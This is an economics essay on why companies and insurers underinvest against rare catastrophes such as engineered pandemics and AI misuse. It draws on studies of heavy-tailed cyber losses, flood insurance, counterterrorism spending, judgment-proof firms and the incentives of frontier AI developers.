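Electricity companies can learn from minor intrusions the way banks learn from fraud. But they would learn from a deliberate attempt to cause a long blackout only after the damage was done, and the repairs might depend on equipment that nobody has in stock. The case for waiting therefore applies to only part of their security budget.

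The argument for waiting on fraud doesn't apply to an engineered pandemic. A country might survive the first one and prepare better for the next, but the first could kill a great many people. Money also can't buy a vaccine on the day it is needed unless someone has already developed it and built the factories to make it.

In the earlier example of the $500 billion catastrophe, delaying the safeguard for a year would save $10 million but cost society $50 million in expected harm. The delay makes sense only if the buyer learns something worth at least $40 million during that year.

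The buyer would learn almost nothing from a year without an attack. Suppose the annual chance of an attack is either 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000, and the buyer thinks these equally likely. After such a year, the buyer's probability for the higher figure falls from 50% to 49.98%. But the company in the consultant example learned everything it needed in one month, at a cost of at most $200,000.

Buyers can still learn about the risk of rare attacks without waiting for one to succeed. Laboratory tests of what an AI model enables people to do, intelligence about hostile groups and reports of failed attempts could all help buyers estimate that risk, as shared breach reports do for ordinary attacks.

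Delaying a particular defence can also be reasonable, even against a catastrophe. If a much cheaper air filter will be on sale in two years, for example, fitting today's model in every building may be wasteful. The buyer should compare the money saved by waiting with the expected harm from two more years of exposure.

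## Why do records of past losses understate rare catastrophes?

Most records of past losses are too short to contain a rare catastrophe, so they usually make one look less likely than it is. The records also leave out failed attacks and losses that victims don't disclose. People who judge a danger by their own experience tend to give rare events too little weight, at least until one happens. A recent and shocking catastrophe can instead lead to far too much spending.

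### Short records

If a catastrophe has a 1-in-1,000 chance of happening each year, the chance of 30 years without one is 0.999^30, or 97%. Anyone who estimated the risk from one of those 30-year records would put it at zero. The other 3% of records would overstate the risk, because even one catastrophe in 30 years suggests a yearly chance of 1 in 30, about 33 times the true figure.

Companies can make up for their short records of ordinary attacks by pooling them. A thousand similar companies with 30 years of records each have 30,000 company-years of history, so an attack with a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of hitting each company would show up about 30 times. Pooling doesn't help with an engineered pandemic, because it would hit every company at once and the combined records still cover only the same 30 years.

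Heavy-tailed losses cause a similar problem even where incidents are common. Suppose every incident costs one of five amounts, each ten times larger than the one before but one-fifth as common.

| Cost of incident | Share of incidents | Expected number in 100 incidents | Contribution to the true average |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 80% | 80 | $0.8 million |
| $10 million | 16% | 16 | $1.6 million |
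| $100 million | 3.2% | 3.2 | $3.2 million |
| $1 billion | 0.64% | 0.64 | $6.4 million |
| $10 billion | 0.13% | 0.13 | $12.8 million |

The true average loss is $24.8 million per incident, and more than half of it comes from the $10 billion incidents. A record of 100 incidents has only a 12% chance of including one. A fairly typical record might have 81 incidents at $1 million, 16 at $10 million and 3 at $100 million, for an average of $5.4 million.

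About four records in five would give an average loss below the true average. A few would give one that is far too high, because a single $10 billion incident raises the average of 100 incidents above $100 million. These errors balance out over many records, but a company usually has only one record.

### How heavy is the tail of cyber losses?

The tail index is a number that describes how heavy a tail is. A lower index means that extremes matter more. In the example, a tenfold larger loss is five times rarer, which gives an index of 0.7, because 10^0.7 is about 5. With an index of 1, it would be ten times rarer.

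When the tail exponent is below 1, each tenfold step up in loss size adds more to the average than the step before. If losses had no upper limit, the average would be infinite. Real losses can't exceed the world's total wealth, but the recorded average will tend to keep rising as the record grows and includes larger losses.

Several estimates of the index for cyber losses are below 1. In *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks*, Maillart and Sornette (2008) studied how many people's identities each breach exposed and found an index of 0.7, give or take 0.1. At that value, a record ten times longer would typically show an average about 2.7 times higher. The review *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024) cites estimates of 0.6 to 0.7 for cyber losses from Eling and Wirfs (2019) and Eling and Schnell (2020).

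The estimate in *Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk* (2022) is higher, at about 1.24. The tail is still very heavy, but the average is finite. The data are complaints about cybercrime, 87% of them about fraud, which may explain some of the difference. Maillart and Sornette counted identities rather than money, and researchers still debate how closely the two are related.

The disagreement matters most for the largest losses. A $100 billion loss is about 25 times rarer than a $1 billion loss if the index is 0.7, and about 300 times rarer if it is 1.24.

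The newest estimate comes from Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026), in *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*. They started from a list of 24 cyber catastrophes over 30 years, each costing at least $800 million. Only six happened in the last decade, too few to show how their sizes are distributed. So they used a language model to search insurance claims from 2020 to 2024 for smaller events that hit at least two organisations, and found more than 150. They ranked events by number of victims, as a proxy for cost. All four catastrophes from those years were in the top ten.

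Henderson and colleagues found that events ten times larger were five to seven times rarer. The largest event in a five-year record happens about once in five years. An event 100 times larger is two tenfold steps up, and each step makes it a little over six times rarer, so they estimate that it happens about once in 206 years. Such an event would cost $100 billion to $250 billion.

| Source | What the data count | Tail index | A tenfold larger loss is rarer by |
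|---|---|---|---|
| Maillart and Sornette | Identities exposed per breach | 0.6–0.8 | 4–6 times |
| Eling and others, cited in *Infinite-mean models in risk management* | Cyber losses | 0.6–0.7 | 4–5 times |
| *Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk* | Cybercrime complaints | 1.24 | 17 times |
| Henderson and colleagues | Victims per event | About 0.7–0.85 | 5–7 times |

The 206-year figure is far outside the range of the data. It depends on the assumption that the same process produces both small and giant events. That assumption may be reasonable for a faulty software update, such as the CrowdStrike failure, one of the four catastrophes, but it is harder to defend for a deliberate attack on a power grid, where the attacker chooses how much damage to aim for.

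Heavy tails also occur outside cyber losses. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* lists a tail index of about 0.9 for a French insurer's marine losses and 0.7 to 1.2 for banks' operational losses. Henderson and colleagues consider their largest event catastrophic but not extraordinary by the standards of other insurance.

A company can still understate the tail if it picks a convenient formula for its losses. *Modeling Local Exploit Hazard* (2026) suggests drawing the cost of each incident from a log-normal distribution, which analysts can fit to an industry's published median and 95th-percentile losses. The paper acknowledges that this method captures the gap between ordinary and bad incidents but understates the extreme tail.

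### Missing losses and invented ones

Many losses never reach a usable record. *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (Malavasi, Peters and colleagues, 2021) used a commercial database of 132,126 cyber events from 2008 to 2020. Only 3,792 of them, under 3%, had both a loss figure and the company details the researchers needed. The researchers expected the database to miss many other events because companies fear for their reputations. Gordon and colleagues found that companies disclose very little about their security until they suffer a major breach, and that what they do disclose is mostly boilerplate.

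Failed attacks leave no loss to record. Mueller and Stewart (2014), in *Evaluating Counterterrorism Spending*, counted 54 cases since September 2001 in which Islamist terrorists planned or carried out violence inside the United States. The attackers killed 19 people in total, so a record of deaths would miss many of the plots. The missing plots would not necessarily have caused large losses, though. Some plotters hoped to topple buildings, but Mueller and Stewart judged that this was well beyond their abilities.

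Insurers sometimes record a loss without recording AI's part in it. Hinton (2026), in *AI Losses Are Hiding Inside Other Insurance Claims, Allianz Says*, reports on a November study by Allianz Commercial. Businesses rank AI as their second-biggest risk, yet it doesn't make the top 20 in claims data. Allianz says this is because many AI losses are recorded under cyber, product liability or company directors' liability, and most insurers can't yet track them separately.

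In one of Allianz's cases, an outage hit a platform that a large retailer used for AI-run forecasting, stock control and warehousing. Staff went back to paper, picked the wrong products and fell behind. Allianz's head of AI claims said that dependence on AI had contributed more to the loss than the outage itself, although the incident looks like an ordinary cyber claim. Allianz's *AI Risk* describes a "grey area" of incidents in which AI probably played a part but nobody can prove it.

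A loss from AI misuse stays in the total even when it is filed under another heading, so a company that sees its cyber losses rising may buy better general defences, and those may help against AI too. But the filing makes losses from AI misuse look smaller than they are, although the FBI has put Americans' losses to AI-related cybercrime at $893 million for 2025. Allianz describes confirmed AI losses as the tip of the iceberg, but that is a judgement rather than a count, and Allianz sells insurance. Even correctly labelled records wouldn't reveal much about catastrophic misuse, because they can only describe losses that have already happened.

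Some loss estimates are too high. In *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys*, Florêncio and Herley (2011) examined the surveys behind many cybercrime figures. If a survey of 1,000 people represents a population of 200 million, each answer counts 200,000 times. One person who claims to have lost $50,000 then adds $10 billion to the national total, whether or not the claim is true. The errors don't cancel out, because people can exaggerate a loss without limit but can't report a loss below zero.

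A 2006 US government survey of identity theft came close to this kind of error. The researchers threw out two of the answers from about 5,000 people, one of them a claim for stolen intellectual property. Keeping both would have raised the national estimate by $37.3 billion, to more than three times the published figure.

Rare crimes are especially hard to survey. If 1% of people have suffered a crime and 1% are habitual liars, up to half of the reported victims may have made up their losses. Even honest answers can produce a misleading estimate. In an example from Florêncio and Herley, a crime affects 2% of people, so a survey of 1,000 finds about 20 victims. If the losses are as unequal as wealth in the United States, one of those 20 will account for about half of the estimate.

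These surveys cover crimes like phishing and identity theft, which are common enough to ask people about, but a catastrophe that hasn't happened has no victims to survey. Published figures may therefore overstate everyday cybercrime while short records understate disasters, and both errors would push spending towards everyday crime.

### Learning the odds from experience

Buyers can also misjudge a rare event because of how they learned about it. Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004), in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, asked 100 students in Israel to choose between pairs of gambles. Half read the amounts and the odds. The others saw only two buttons on a screen, each of which drew an outcome from one of the gambles when pressed. They could press the buttons as often as they liked before choosing which gamble to play for real money.

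| Choice | Took the option with the rare outcome, knowing the odds | Took it after sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Lose 3 points for certain, or a 10% chance of losing 32 | 36% | 72% |
| Win 3 points for certain, or a 10% chance of winning 32 | 48% | 20% |
| A 25% chance of winning 3 points, or a 2.5% chance of winning 32 | 64% | 12% |

The first choice is the most like a security decision, because it sets a small certain loss against a small chance of a large one. Students who had learned by sampling were twice as likely to take the risk as those who were told the odds. They were also less likely to bet on a rare win, so they weren't simply keener on gambling but chose as if rare outcomes hardly mattered. The choices of the students who were told the odds matched the usual laboratory finding that people give rare events too much weight when they are told the probabilities.

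The students who sampled typically pressed the buttons about 15 times in total, or about seven times per button. Seven draws will miss an outcome with a 10% chance almost half the time. Across all problems, 78% of these students saw the rare outcome less often than its odds implied. In the first choice in the table, all 12 students who had seen too few large losses took the risk, compared with 6 of the other 13. Recent draws also mattered more. The second half of a student's draws correctly predicted 75% of the choices, compared with 59% for the first half.

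The students may not have misjudged anything. Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, describe an objection by Fox and Hadar (2006), who attributed the result to sampling error, since many students had not seen the rare outcome often enough. Barron and Ursino argue that sampling error does not fully explain the result.

Giving managers the odds of rare catastrophes should fix the problem if they only lack data, but it won't be enough if people also discount rare events that they have seen. In any case, nobody can give managers reliable odds for catastrophic AI misuse, so they are left with their own experience of years without it.

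The experiment is better evidence for the direction of the error than for its size. The largest prize was worth 64 cents, and the students decided alone, without a board or a risk department. The "rare" outcomes had a chance of between 2.5% and 20%, far higher than 1 in 1,000.

### Flood insurance after floods

Homeowners in the United States make a similar mistake, with much more at stake, when they decide each year whether to buy flood insurance. The federal government sets the prices, which don't go up after a flood, and homeowners can consult flood maps and decades of local records. In *Learning about an Infrequent Event*, Gallagher (2013) used data on policies across the country to study how insurance purchases change after a large regional flood.

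The number of flood insurance policies per person peaked the year after a flood, at 9% above its level the year before. It then fell steadily, and after nine years Gallagher could no longer detect any effect. One more flood adds little to a 50-year record, so homeowners who used all the available information would barely have changed their behaviour.

People also responded to floods they had only heard about. In communities that stayed dry but shared a local television market with a flooded one, purchases rose by about a third as much as in the flooded one. The rise was the same whether or not the two places had similar flood histories. Local stations ran about three times as many flood stories when a major flood hit their market. Purchases also rose by about the same amount after cheap floods as after expensive ones, so homeowners don't seem to have been learning how much a flood would cost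 them.

Gallagher concluded that people give recent floods more weight than older ones. They may forget the older floods, or new residents may never have known about them. The evidence on new residents is mixed. Insurance take-up fell back faster in places with growing populations, but there was no clear difference between counties with high and low migration.

Dropping a flood policy can be reasonable, because most owners pay 30% to 40% more than their expected damage. Even so, many people probably have too little cover. Choi, Diffenbaugh and Burke cite estimates that more than two-thirds of properties exposed to flooding have no flood insurance.

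It is hard to tell whether companies forget in the same way. The 2026 ransomware study found that victims had broader defences than other firms, but it measured those defences only once after the attacks, in 2022, so it can't show whether the victims later let them lapse.

### Overspending after September 2001

Governments sometimes spend far too much on a rare catastrophe. Mueller and Stewart estimate that the United States spent about $25 billion a year on domestic counterterrorism before September 2001 and about $75 billion a year more than that a decade later, in 2010 dollars and excluding the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. By 2008, federal spending on homeland security exceeded spending on all crime by $15 billion, according to a figure they cite in *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security* (2011). Much less of the money went to frequent losses like fraud.

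Mueller and Stewart calculated how many attacks would have to happen without any defences for the extra $75 billion in spending to break even, assuming that it halved the risk. The table gives their results.

| Type of attack | Cost of one attack | Attacks needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| Boston Marathon bombing, 2013 | $500 million | 300 a year |
| London bombings, 2005 | $5 billion | 30 a year |
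| September 2001 | $200 billion | 3 every 4 years |
| Nuclear bomb in a port | $1 trillion | 1 every 7 years |
| Nuclear bomb at Grand Central Station, New York | $5 trillion | 1 every 33 years |

Mueller and Stewart thought these numbers were implausibly high and concluded that the increase was probably too large. I think they are right about bombings, but the last row depends almost entirely on rare catastrophes.

 

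Someone who expected terrorists to destroy part of Manhattan every 30 years would find the counterterrorism spending worthwhile. Mueller and Stewart consider such an attack very unlikely. The dozen years of mostly small plots after 2001 can't show whether they are right, because an attack expected once in several decades probably wouldn't have happened in that time anyway. The plotters' lack of skill is better evidence that such an attack is unlikely.

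Their 2011 article attributes the overspending partly to "probability neglect", the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's term for focusing on how bad an outcome would be and ignoring how unlikely it is. For example, the Department of Homeland Security often gave possible targets up to 80 points for vulnerability and consequences and up to 20 for the likelihood of an attack. It added the scores instead of multiplying them, so a target with no chance of being attacked could still qualify for protection.

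Some of the money also went to narrow defences. Air marshals and full-body scanners together cost nearly as much as the FBI's counterterrorism work, which cost about $3 billion a year, but Mueller and Stewart found that their effect on risk was negligible compared with the alternatives. Scanners deal only with hijackings and bombs that passengers carry on their bodies, whereas the FBI can move its staff as threats change. The FBI's counterterrorism spending would pay for itself if, once every 60 years, it reduced the harm from an attack on the scale of September 2001 by 90%.

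The homeowners and the US government both responded to recent events that people had watched on television. Such rare events get money, sometimes too much, while equally dangerous ones that nobody has seen get little. Trout (2025), who works at a company that insures AI, sees the same risk among frontier developers. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* lists overconfidence and availability bias (judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind) among the industry's distortions.

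There is no example of catastrophic AI misuse yet. If the response to the September 2001 attacks is any guide, the first would lead to a lot of new spending, much of it on preventing a repeat of the same attack.

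## Why does a company ignore most of the harm a catastrophe would do?

A company ignores most of the harm because other people would bear it. The company in the earlier example has $20 billion to lose in a catastrophe that would cost society $500 billion, so only 4% of the damage affects its decisions. Careless rivals and the hope of a government rescue can further weaken its incentive to prevent the catastrophe. Very large companies have more to lose, but the worst disasters would cost more than any company owns.

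### How much protection is worth buying?

*The Economics of Information Security Investment* (Gordon and Loeb, 2002) sets out a widely cited model of security spending. In it, a company wants to protect something, such as a customer list. Suppose there is a 50% chance that someone will try to steal the list, a 40% chance that the attempt will succeed, and a loss of $1 million if it does. The company's expected loss, E, is 50% × 40% × $1 million, or $200,000.

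The company can spend an amount z to make a successful attack less likely. Gordon and Loeb assume that each extra dollar helps a little less than the one before, and that no amount makes the list perfectly safe. The company should choose the z that gives the largest value of:

expected loss avoided − z

A company should keep spending on security until the last dollar prevents one dollar of expected loss. It should never spend as much as E, its expected loss with no security spending, because some risk would remain and the company would be worse off than if it had spent nothing.

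The best amount to spend, z, depends on how quickly spending reduces the risk. In one of the two standard cases, every extra dollar removes the same proportion of the remaining risk, so spending z cuts the expected loss from E to E × e^(−kz), where k measures how well the defences work. The best z is then ln(kE)/k. This is a fraction ln(kE)/(kE) of the original expected loss, which is never more than 1/e, or about 37%.

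In the other standard case, spending z divides the expected loss by (1 + αz)^β, where α and β measure how well the defences work. The best spending again stays below 37% of E, and when β is 1 it is at most 25%. For example, with β at 1, if the first $100,000 would halve an expected loss of $400,000, the company should spend exactly $100,000 and accept the remaining risk.

A company may be right to spend nothing on protecting its most exposed assets, because protection can cost more than it saves. In one of Gordon and Loeb's examples, with $400,000 at stake, extra security is worth buying only if an attack has roughly a 10% to 70% chance of succeeding. Below that range the asset is already fairly safe, and above it each extra dollar reduces the risk too little.

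The 37% limit assumes that the company already has some security and can add to it gradually. A company that must first pay a large fixed cost, such as the cost of a secure facility, may have to spend a larger share, or may spend nothing. Gordon and Loeb also left open whether the limit holds for every reasonable formula.

Gordon and Loeb also wrote that their model is "not intended to cover protection of national/public assets" or other cases where a loss could be catastrophic. It assumes that the company is risk-neutral, meaning that it considers a certain loss of $1 million and a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing $1 billion equally bad. That is unrealistic if losing $1 billion would ruin the company, and a company that feared ruin would spend more. The 37% figure is therefore not a ceiling on spending against catastrophes, and applying the model to one gives only a rough illustration.

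### Counting harm to other people

The company in the 2002 model counts only its own losses. *Externalities and the Magnitude of Cyber Security Underinvestment by Private Sector Firms* (2015) extends the model to include harm to others. The most a company should spend, from society's point of view, then rises by 37% of that expected harm. If the expected loss is $1 million for the company and $4 million for other people, the ceiling is about $1.8 million instead of $370,000.

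Gordon and colleagues give the example of a company that catches a computer virus and passes it on to its business partners. The company ignores the partners' losses unless they can trace the virus back to the company and hold it liable for them. The Maryland executives' answers suggest that some companies think this way.

The example of fraud and catastrophe shows how large the gap can be. Suppose that spending z million dollars a year on either threat cuts its expected loss from E to E/(1 + 0.1z), also in millions. The first $10 million halves the loss, and the next $10 million brings it down to a third of the original. The best spending is then:

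z = (√(0.1E) − 1) / 0.1

| Millions of dollars a year | Fraud, as the company sees it | Catastrophe, as the company sees it | Catastrophe, as society sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss with no spending | 50 | 20 | 500 |
| Best spending | 12.4 | 4.1 | 60.7 |
| Expected loss that remains | 22.4 | 14.1 | 70.7 |

The company spends three times as much on preventing fraud as on preventing the catastrophe, although the catastrophe's expected cost to society is ten times higher. The $4.1 million it spends on the catastrophe cuts the chance of one from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 1,400 a year, which leaves society with an expected loss of $354 million a year. Spending $60.7 million would cut the chance to about 1 in 7,100. The extra $57 million would spare society $283 million a year in expected harm, or about $5 for each extra dollar.

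These numbers depend on an invented formula, and defences against catastrophe may work less well than defences against fraud. In this example, weaker defences would widen the gap between the best amount for the company to spend and the best amount for society. If halving the risk of catastrophe took $100 million instead of $10 million, the best amount for society would rise to $124 million. The best amount for the company would fall to zero, because even its first dollar would save it only 20 cents.

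### Owning too little to pay

The gap arises because the company is judgment-proof, meaning that it cannot pay for all the harm it might cause. The legal economist Steven Shavell analysed this problem in 1986. The less the owners have to lose, the less they spend to prevent the same $500 billion catastrophe.

| What the owners could lose | Company's best spending per year |
|---|---|
| $10 billion or less | Nothing |
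| $20 billion | $4.1 million |
| $100 billion | $21.6 million |
| $500 billion or more | $60.7 million |

A judgment-proof company also has little reason to limit the damage once a disaster begins. Suppose an emergency plan would cut the harm from $500 billion to $100 billion without making the catastrophe any less likely. The expected harm to society would fall by $400 million a year, but the company would still lose its whole $20 billion if the catastrophe happened, so it would gain nothing from the plan.

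There is some evidence that companies behave this way. Trout cites studies by Ringleb and Wiggins (1990) and Boomhower (2019) that found strong signs of the effect in cases of environmental damage, where companies can go bankrupt before paying for a clean-up.

He also describes two reasons why the effect may be weaker than it looks. One, from Beard (1990), is that a company close to bankruptcy pays for precautions partly with money that would otherwise go to accident victims, so its owners bear only part of the cost and could even buy too many precautions. But this matters only if an accident is fairly likely. At odds of 1 in 1,000, victims would almost never have claimed the money, so the owners bear nearly the whole cost.

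The other reason is that when a company fails, its owners lose its future profits as well as its current assets. If the $20 billion company could expect future profits worth another $80 billion, its owners would have $100 billion to lose, and the best amount for it to spend would rise from $4.1 million to $21.6 million.

Evans and Gilpatric (2017), whose model Trout describes, found that this wish to survive can make a company either more or less careful. A company whose main danger is a ruinous lawsuit may take more care than society needs. A company whose main danger is poor sales takes even less care than its limited assets alone would lead it to take, because spending money on safety makes it more likely to run out of cash. A young company that loses money every year is more likely to be in the second group.

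### When safety depends on other companies

Some defences work only if everyone adopts them. The economist Hal Varian studied this problem in computer systems, and *Security investment (failures) in five economic environments* (Grossklags, Christin and Chuang, 2008) extended his work to networks of any size. In the paper's weakest-link game, a network is only as safe as its least careful member, since an intruder who guesses one weak password may be able to reach everything else. Each member can buy protection, which helps the whole network, or measures such as backups, which reduce only its own losses.

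Suppose ten companies share a network and each expects to lose $1 million a year to attacks. Protection costs each company $400,000 and prevents the losses only if all ten buy it. Backups cost each company $600,000 and work whatever the others do. If all ten buy protection, each is $600,000 better off, which is the best result for everyone.

But each company has to guess what the others will do. If it thinks each of the other nine is 95% likely to buy protection, the chance that all nine do is only 63%. Protection is then worth an average of $230,000 to the company after costs, while backups are worth $400,000. The company sensibly buys backups, and the others may do the same, even though they all wanted the shared protection.

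Free riding, in which a company leaves the work to others, is easiest to see when safety depends on everyone's average effort. In that case, a company that spends $400,000 on protection prevents a tenth of the losses across the network but saves itself only $100,000. No company buys protection, even though each would gain $600,000 if all ten did.

Howard Kunreuther and Geoffrey Heal used airlines to make a similar point in 2003. An airline gains less from screening its own passengers' bags if its planes also carry unscreened bags from other airlines.

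AI misuse also has a weakest link, because an attacker can look for the capable model with the poorest safeguards. If one developer blocks requests for help with a weapon and an equally capable rival model answers them, the first developer's spending on safeguards may do little for public safety. The developer still has some reason to spend the money, since nobody can then sue it for having helped. But sending the attacker to another model does much less for potential victims than stopping the attack.

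Companies can spend too much on defences that only divert attackers to other targets. A bank that makes its accounts harder to rob may push thieves towards another bank, which may then buy the same defences. *Cybersecurity Investment Guidance* includes diverted attacks in its extension of the 2002 model. Diverted attacks matter most for crimes like fraud, where thieves usually have many similar targets.

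### Expecting the government to help

A company has less reason to prepare for a disaster if it expects the government to rescue it. Economists sometimes call this "charity hazard". In the worked example, a 50% chance of a rescue that saved all the company's assets would cut its expected loss from $20 million to $10 million a year and its best level of security spending from $4.1 million to nothing. A 50% chance that no court would hold it responsible would have the same effect.

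After a cyberattack stopped production at Jaguar Land Rover in 2025, the British government guaranteed a loan to the carmaker, partly to protect its suppliers. The company still had to repay the loan, and there is no sign that it had neglected security because it expected help. But other large employers could reasonably conclude that they might get similar support.

Trout gives two conditions for this problem to arise in frontier AI. A disaster would have to be large enough to need an emergency response, and the government would have to see the industry as too important to lose. He thinks the possible disasters are large enough, and that US administrations of both parties increasingly see AI as critical to the economy and national security.

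The government might also help in less obvious ways than a bailout, such as paying to contain the damage and care for the victims, or offering a damaged company favourable loans and contracts. After the *Deepwater Horizon* oil spill, the companies responsible relied on the government's emergency services and funds, but Trout found that this help was quite limited.

An AI disaster could also turn the public against the industry, and lawmakers might then restrict developers instead of rescuing them. A developer that expects restrictions has more reason to prevent the disaster. The size of this effect is very uncertain because it is hard to predict whether lawmakers would restrict developers or rescue them.

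### People who cannot pay

Some of the people with the most to lose from a catastrophe haven't been born yet. In his Australian Treasury lecture, Andrew Leigh notes that future people cannot vote, bargain, buy insurance, sue for damages or pay anyone to protect them. A company that might cause human extinction therefore faces no claim from them, and their interests affect its decisions only if people alive today care about them.

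This gap matters most for extinction. It adds little for a $500 billion catastrophe, because most of the victims would already be alive. It also depends on the moral view, which not everyone shares, that it is a loss if people who would have had good lives never exist. People who reject that view can still think companies spend too little, because extinction would also kill everyone alive.

Leigh also argues that companies and governments now have stronger reasons to build dangerous capabilities than to build defences against them, even when both would be equally useful to society. In his model, the risk of extinction depends on the stock of each. Companies can sell a more capable AI model, and governments can gain an advantage from one, but much of the benefit of a better defence goes to rivals and future generations.

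### Do these problems apply to frontier developers?

Whether a developer is judgment-proof depends on the size of the disaster. Trout asked whether the main developers could pay a claim of $20 billion, which he takes to be about the most insurers could cover. Using 2025 figures, he found that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon easily could, since each had net assets of hundreds of billions of dollars, but that smaller companies such as Mistral and Cohere plausibly could not.

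OpenAI and Anthropic were harder to judge. They were growing quickly but losing money, and much of their value lay in algorithms, reputation and staff, which a court could not easily turn into cash for victims. They might have been able to raise $20 billion from investors, or investors might have pulled out. Trout concluded that judgment-proofness, a company's inability to pay the damages it owes, was not the industry's main problem. This surprised him because he had argued the opposite in earlier work.

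Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, gives judgment-proofness as one of three main reasons developers spend too little on safety. A company is judgment-proof when it can't pay for all the harm it is liable for. Friedman has very large disasters in mind. Hurricane Katrina did an estimated $125 billion of damage, and one estimate puts the cost of the coronavirus pandemic to the United States at $16 trillion. No AI company could pay for the damage from an engineered pandemic on that scale.

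The two conclusions are compatible. A developer worth $800 billion could in theory pay for a $500 billion catastrophe, so its owners would have good reason to prevent one. If its model helped cause $5 trillion of damage, the developer could pay for at most 16% of it. If that disaster had a 1-in-1,000 chance of happening each year, then under the same spending formula as before, the company would spend $79 million a year on security, while society would want it to spend $214 million.

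Large companies therefore have much more reason to be careful. The $800 billion developer would spend 37% of what society wants, compared with 7% for the $20 billion company in the first example. In a catastrophe, the larger company's owners would lose its value even if little of that money reached the victims. This argument holds well for disasters of up to a few hundred billion dollars, but weakens as the possible harm grows.

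Competition, as well as size, can influence how careful a developer is. Trout suspects that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI wouldn't act very differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash in case of an accident. This is an intuition, but a reasonable one, because a developer can lose a great deal by falling behind its rivals long before any disaster happens.

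Trout reports an estimate that OpenAI spent over $5 billion on research and development in a single year, roughly one and a half times its revenue. He expects competition to produce plenty of the safety work that customers notice. Fixing a model that often makes up facts brings in sales because it makes the model more useful to businesses, while preventing a rare attack on people who aren't customers brings in almost none.

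Safety research may also help competitors. A developer pays the full cost of inventing a better way to control AI systems, but others can use the method once the developer releases it. Friedman makes the same point about alignment software, which rivals could copy or reverse-engineer. Each developer would be better off if all of them paid for such tools, but each saves money by waiting for another to do so.

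Developers may also feel that holding back is pointless. Friedman quotes Musk as saying he had been "dragging my feet" on AI and humanoid robots until he realised that others would build them anyway. He then chose to take part at full speed. Overconfidence may also make a developer go faster. If several companies each estimate the danger, the one that underestimates it most may be the first to build the riskiest system.

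Some evidence suggests that developers neglect catastrophic risks, but it is not conclusive. Trout cites news reports that developers rushed tests for dangerous capabilities or ran them after releasing a model, and that OpenAI disbanded its team working on how to control future superhuman systems. In a survey by Grace and colleagues (2024), 70% of machine-learning researchers thought safety research should have higher priority. Fewer said it should have "much more" priority when the examples included everyday problems such as biased decisions. Trout takes this as a sign that rare and severe risks are the most neglected.

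The survey measures opinions rather than spending. The reports date from before California required large developers to publish and follow plans for catastrophic risk, so developers may behave differently now. None of this evidence shows how much more they should have spent.

Trout works for an AI insurer, which stands to benefit from his proposal that governments make developers buy insurance against catastrophes, although he says the company did not fund his research. Self-interest is a less likely explanation for his finding on judgment-proofness, because judgment-proofness is the usual argument for compulsory insurance and he found it less important than he had expected.

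### Staff and reputation

Employees can make a developer take risks more seriously because they are hard to replace. California does not enforce contracts that stop people from moving to a competitor, so unhappy researchers can leave quickly. In November 2023, more than 700 OpenAI employees threatened to quit after the board removed Altman as chief executive. They had power over the company but used it to bring him back rather than to demand more spending on safety. Staff pressure protects the public only if employees care about the risks the public faces and know enough to foresee them.

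Reputation can be a stronger influence, since one disaster could damage every developer. US nuclear power companies learned this from the Three Mile Island reactor accident in 1979 and set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants, spreads good practice and puts pressure on careless operators. Trout considers it an unusually effective example of industry self-regulation, but says it works partly because a government regulator can take away a plant's licence.

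A shared reputation can also give companies a reason to hide problems. The owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer, and the case began to reveal damaging information about both companies. Other nuclear companies then pressed them to settle.

From 1975, US law required every nuclear operator to help pay for a very large accident at any other operator's plant. This gave operators a financial reason to monitor one another, but they did not create an effective body to do so until after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979.

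## Why does insurance cover routine losses but limit catastrophic ones?

Insurers can cover routine losses cheaply because many small, unrelated claims add up to almost the same total every year. To cover a rare catastrophe, an insurer would have to keep an enormous sum ready all the time, even though most years bring no claims. Insurers have usually capped or excluded such losses. They offered wide cover for nuclear accidents and terrorism only with government support.

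### The price of each promise

Suppose an insurer covers both threats from the earlier example. It expects to pay $50 million a year for about 1,000 frauds. If the frauds are independent, the yearly number typically varies by about 32, or 3%. With $5 million of capital on top of the premiums, the insurer could pay every fraud claim in all but about one year in a thousand.

The catastrophe has an expected cost of $500 million a year, only ten times as much. But the insurer would need $500 billion in the year it happened, and the investors who provide that capital want a return for risking it. The table assumes that they want 8% a year and that the capital backs no other policies.

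| | Fraud | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Expected claims per year | $50 million | $500 million |
| Capital needed | $5 million | $500 billion |
| Cost of that capital per year | $0.4 million | $40 billion |
| Premium before running costs | $50.4 million | $40.5 billion |

The capital for the catastrophe costs 80 times the expected loss. The ratio is the same for a smaller policy, because it equals the 8% return divided by the 0.1% chance of a claim. Capital to cover only the company's own $20 billion would cost $1.6 billion a year, compared with an expected loss of $20 million a year.

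These assumptions overstate the cost. Insurers invest their capital while they wait, so if safe bonds pay 4%, customers have to pay only the other 4%, which is still $20 billion a year. Sharing the capital lowers the cost much more. If the same $500 billion backed 100 independent catastrophes of this size and rarity, each customer's share of the capital cost would be $400 million even at the full 8%, and the premium would be about $900 million, less than twice the expected loss. The capital would fall short if two of the catastrophes happened in the same year, which would occur only about once in 200 years.

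Reinsurers, which insure other insurers, do something similar when they cover hurricanes in one part of the world and earthquakes in another. But nobody has 100 independent $500 billion risks to pool. Trout estimates that insurers could cover at most about $20 billion for one AI developer, which is 4% of the harm in the example.

### Losses that arrive together, and other obstacles

Correlated losses can make a cheap risk expensive to insure. Suppose 1,000 companies each have a 1% chance a year of losing $10 million in a computer failure. An insurer covering them all would pay an average of $100 million a year. If the failures are independent, it will almost never pay more than about $210 million in a year. If the companies all use the same cloud provider and fail exactly when it does, the insurer will pay nothing in about 99 years out of 100 and $10 billion in the other.

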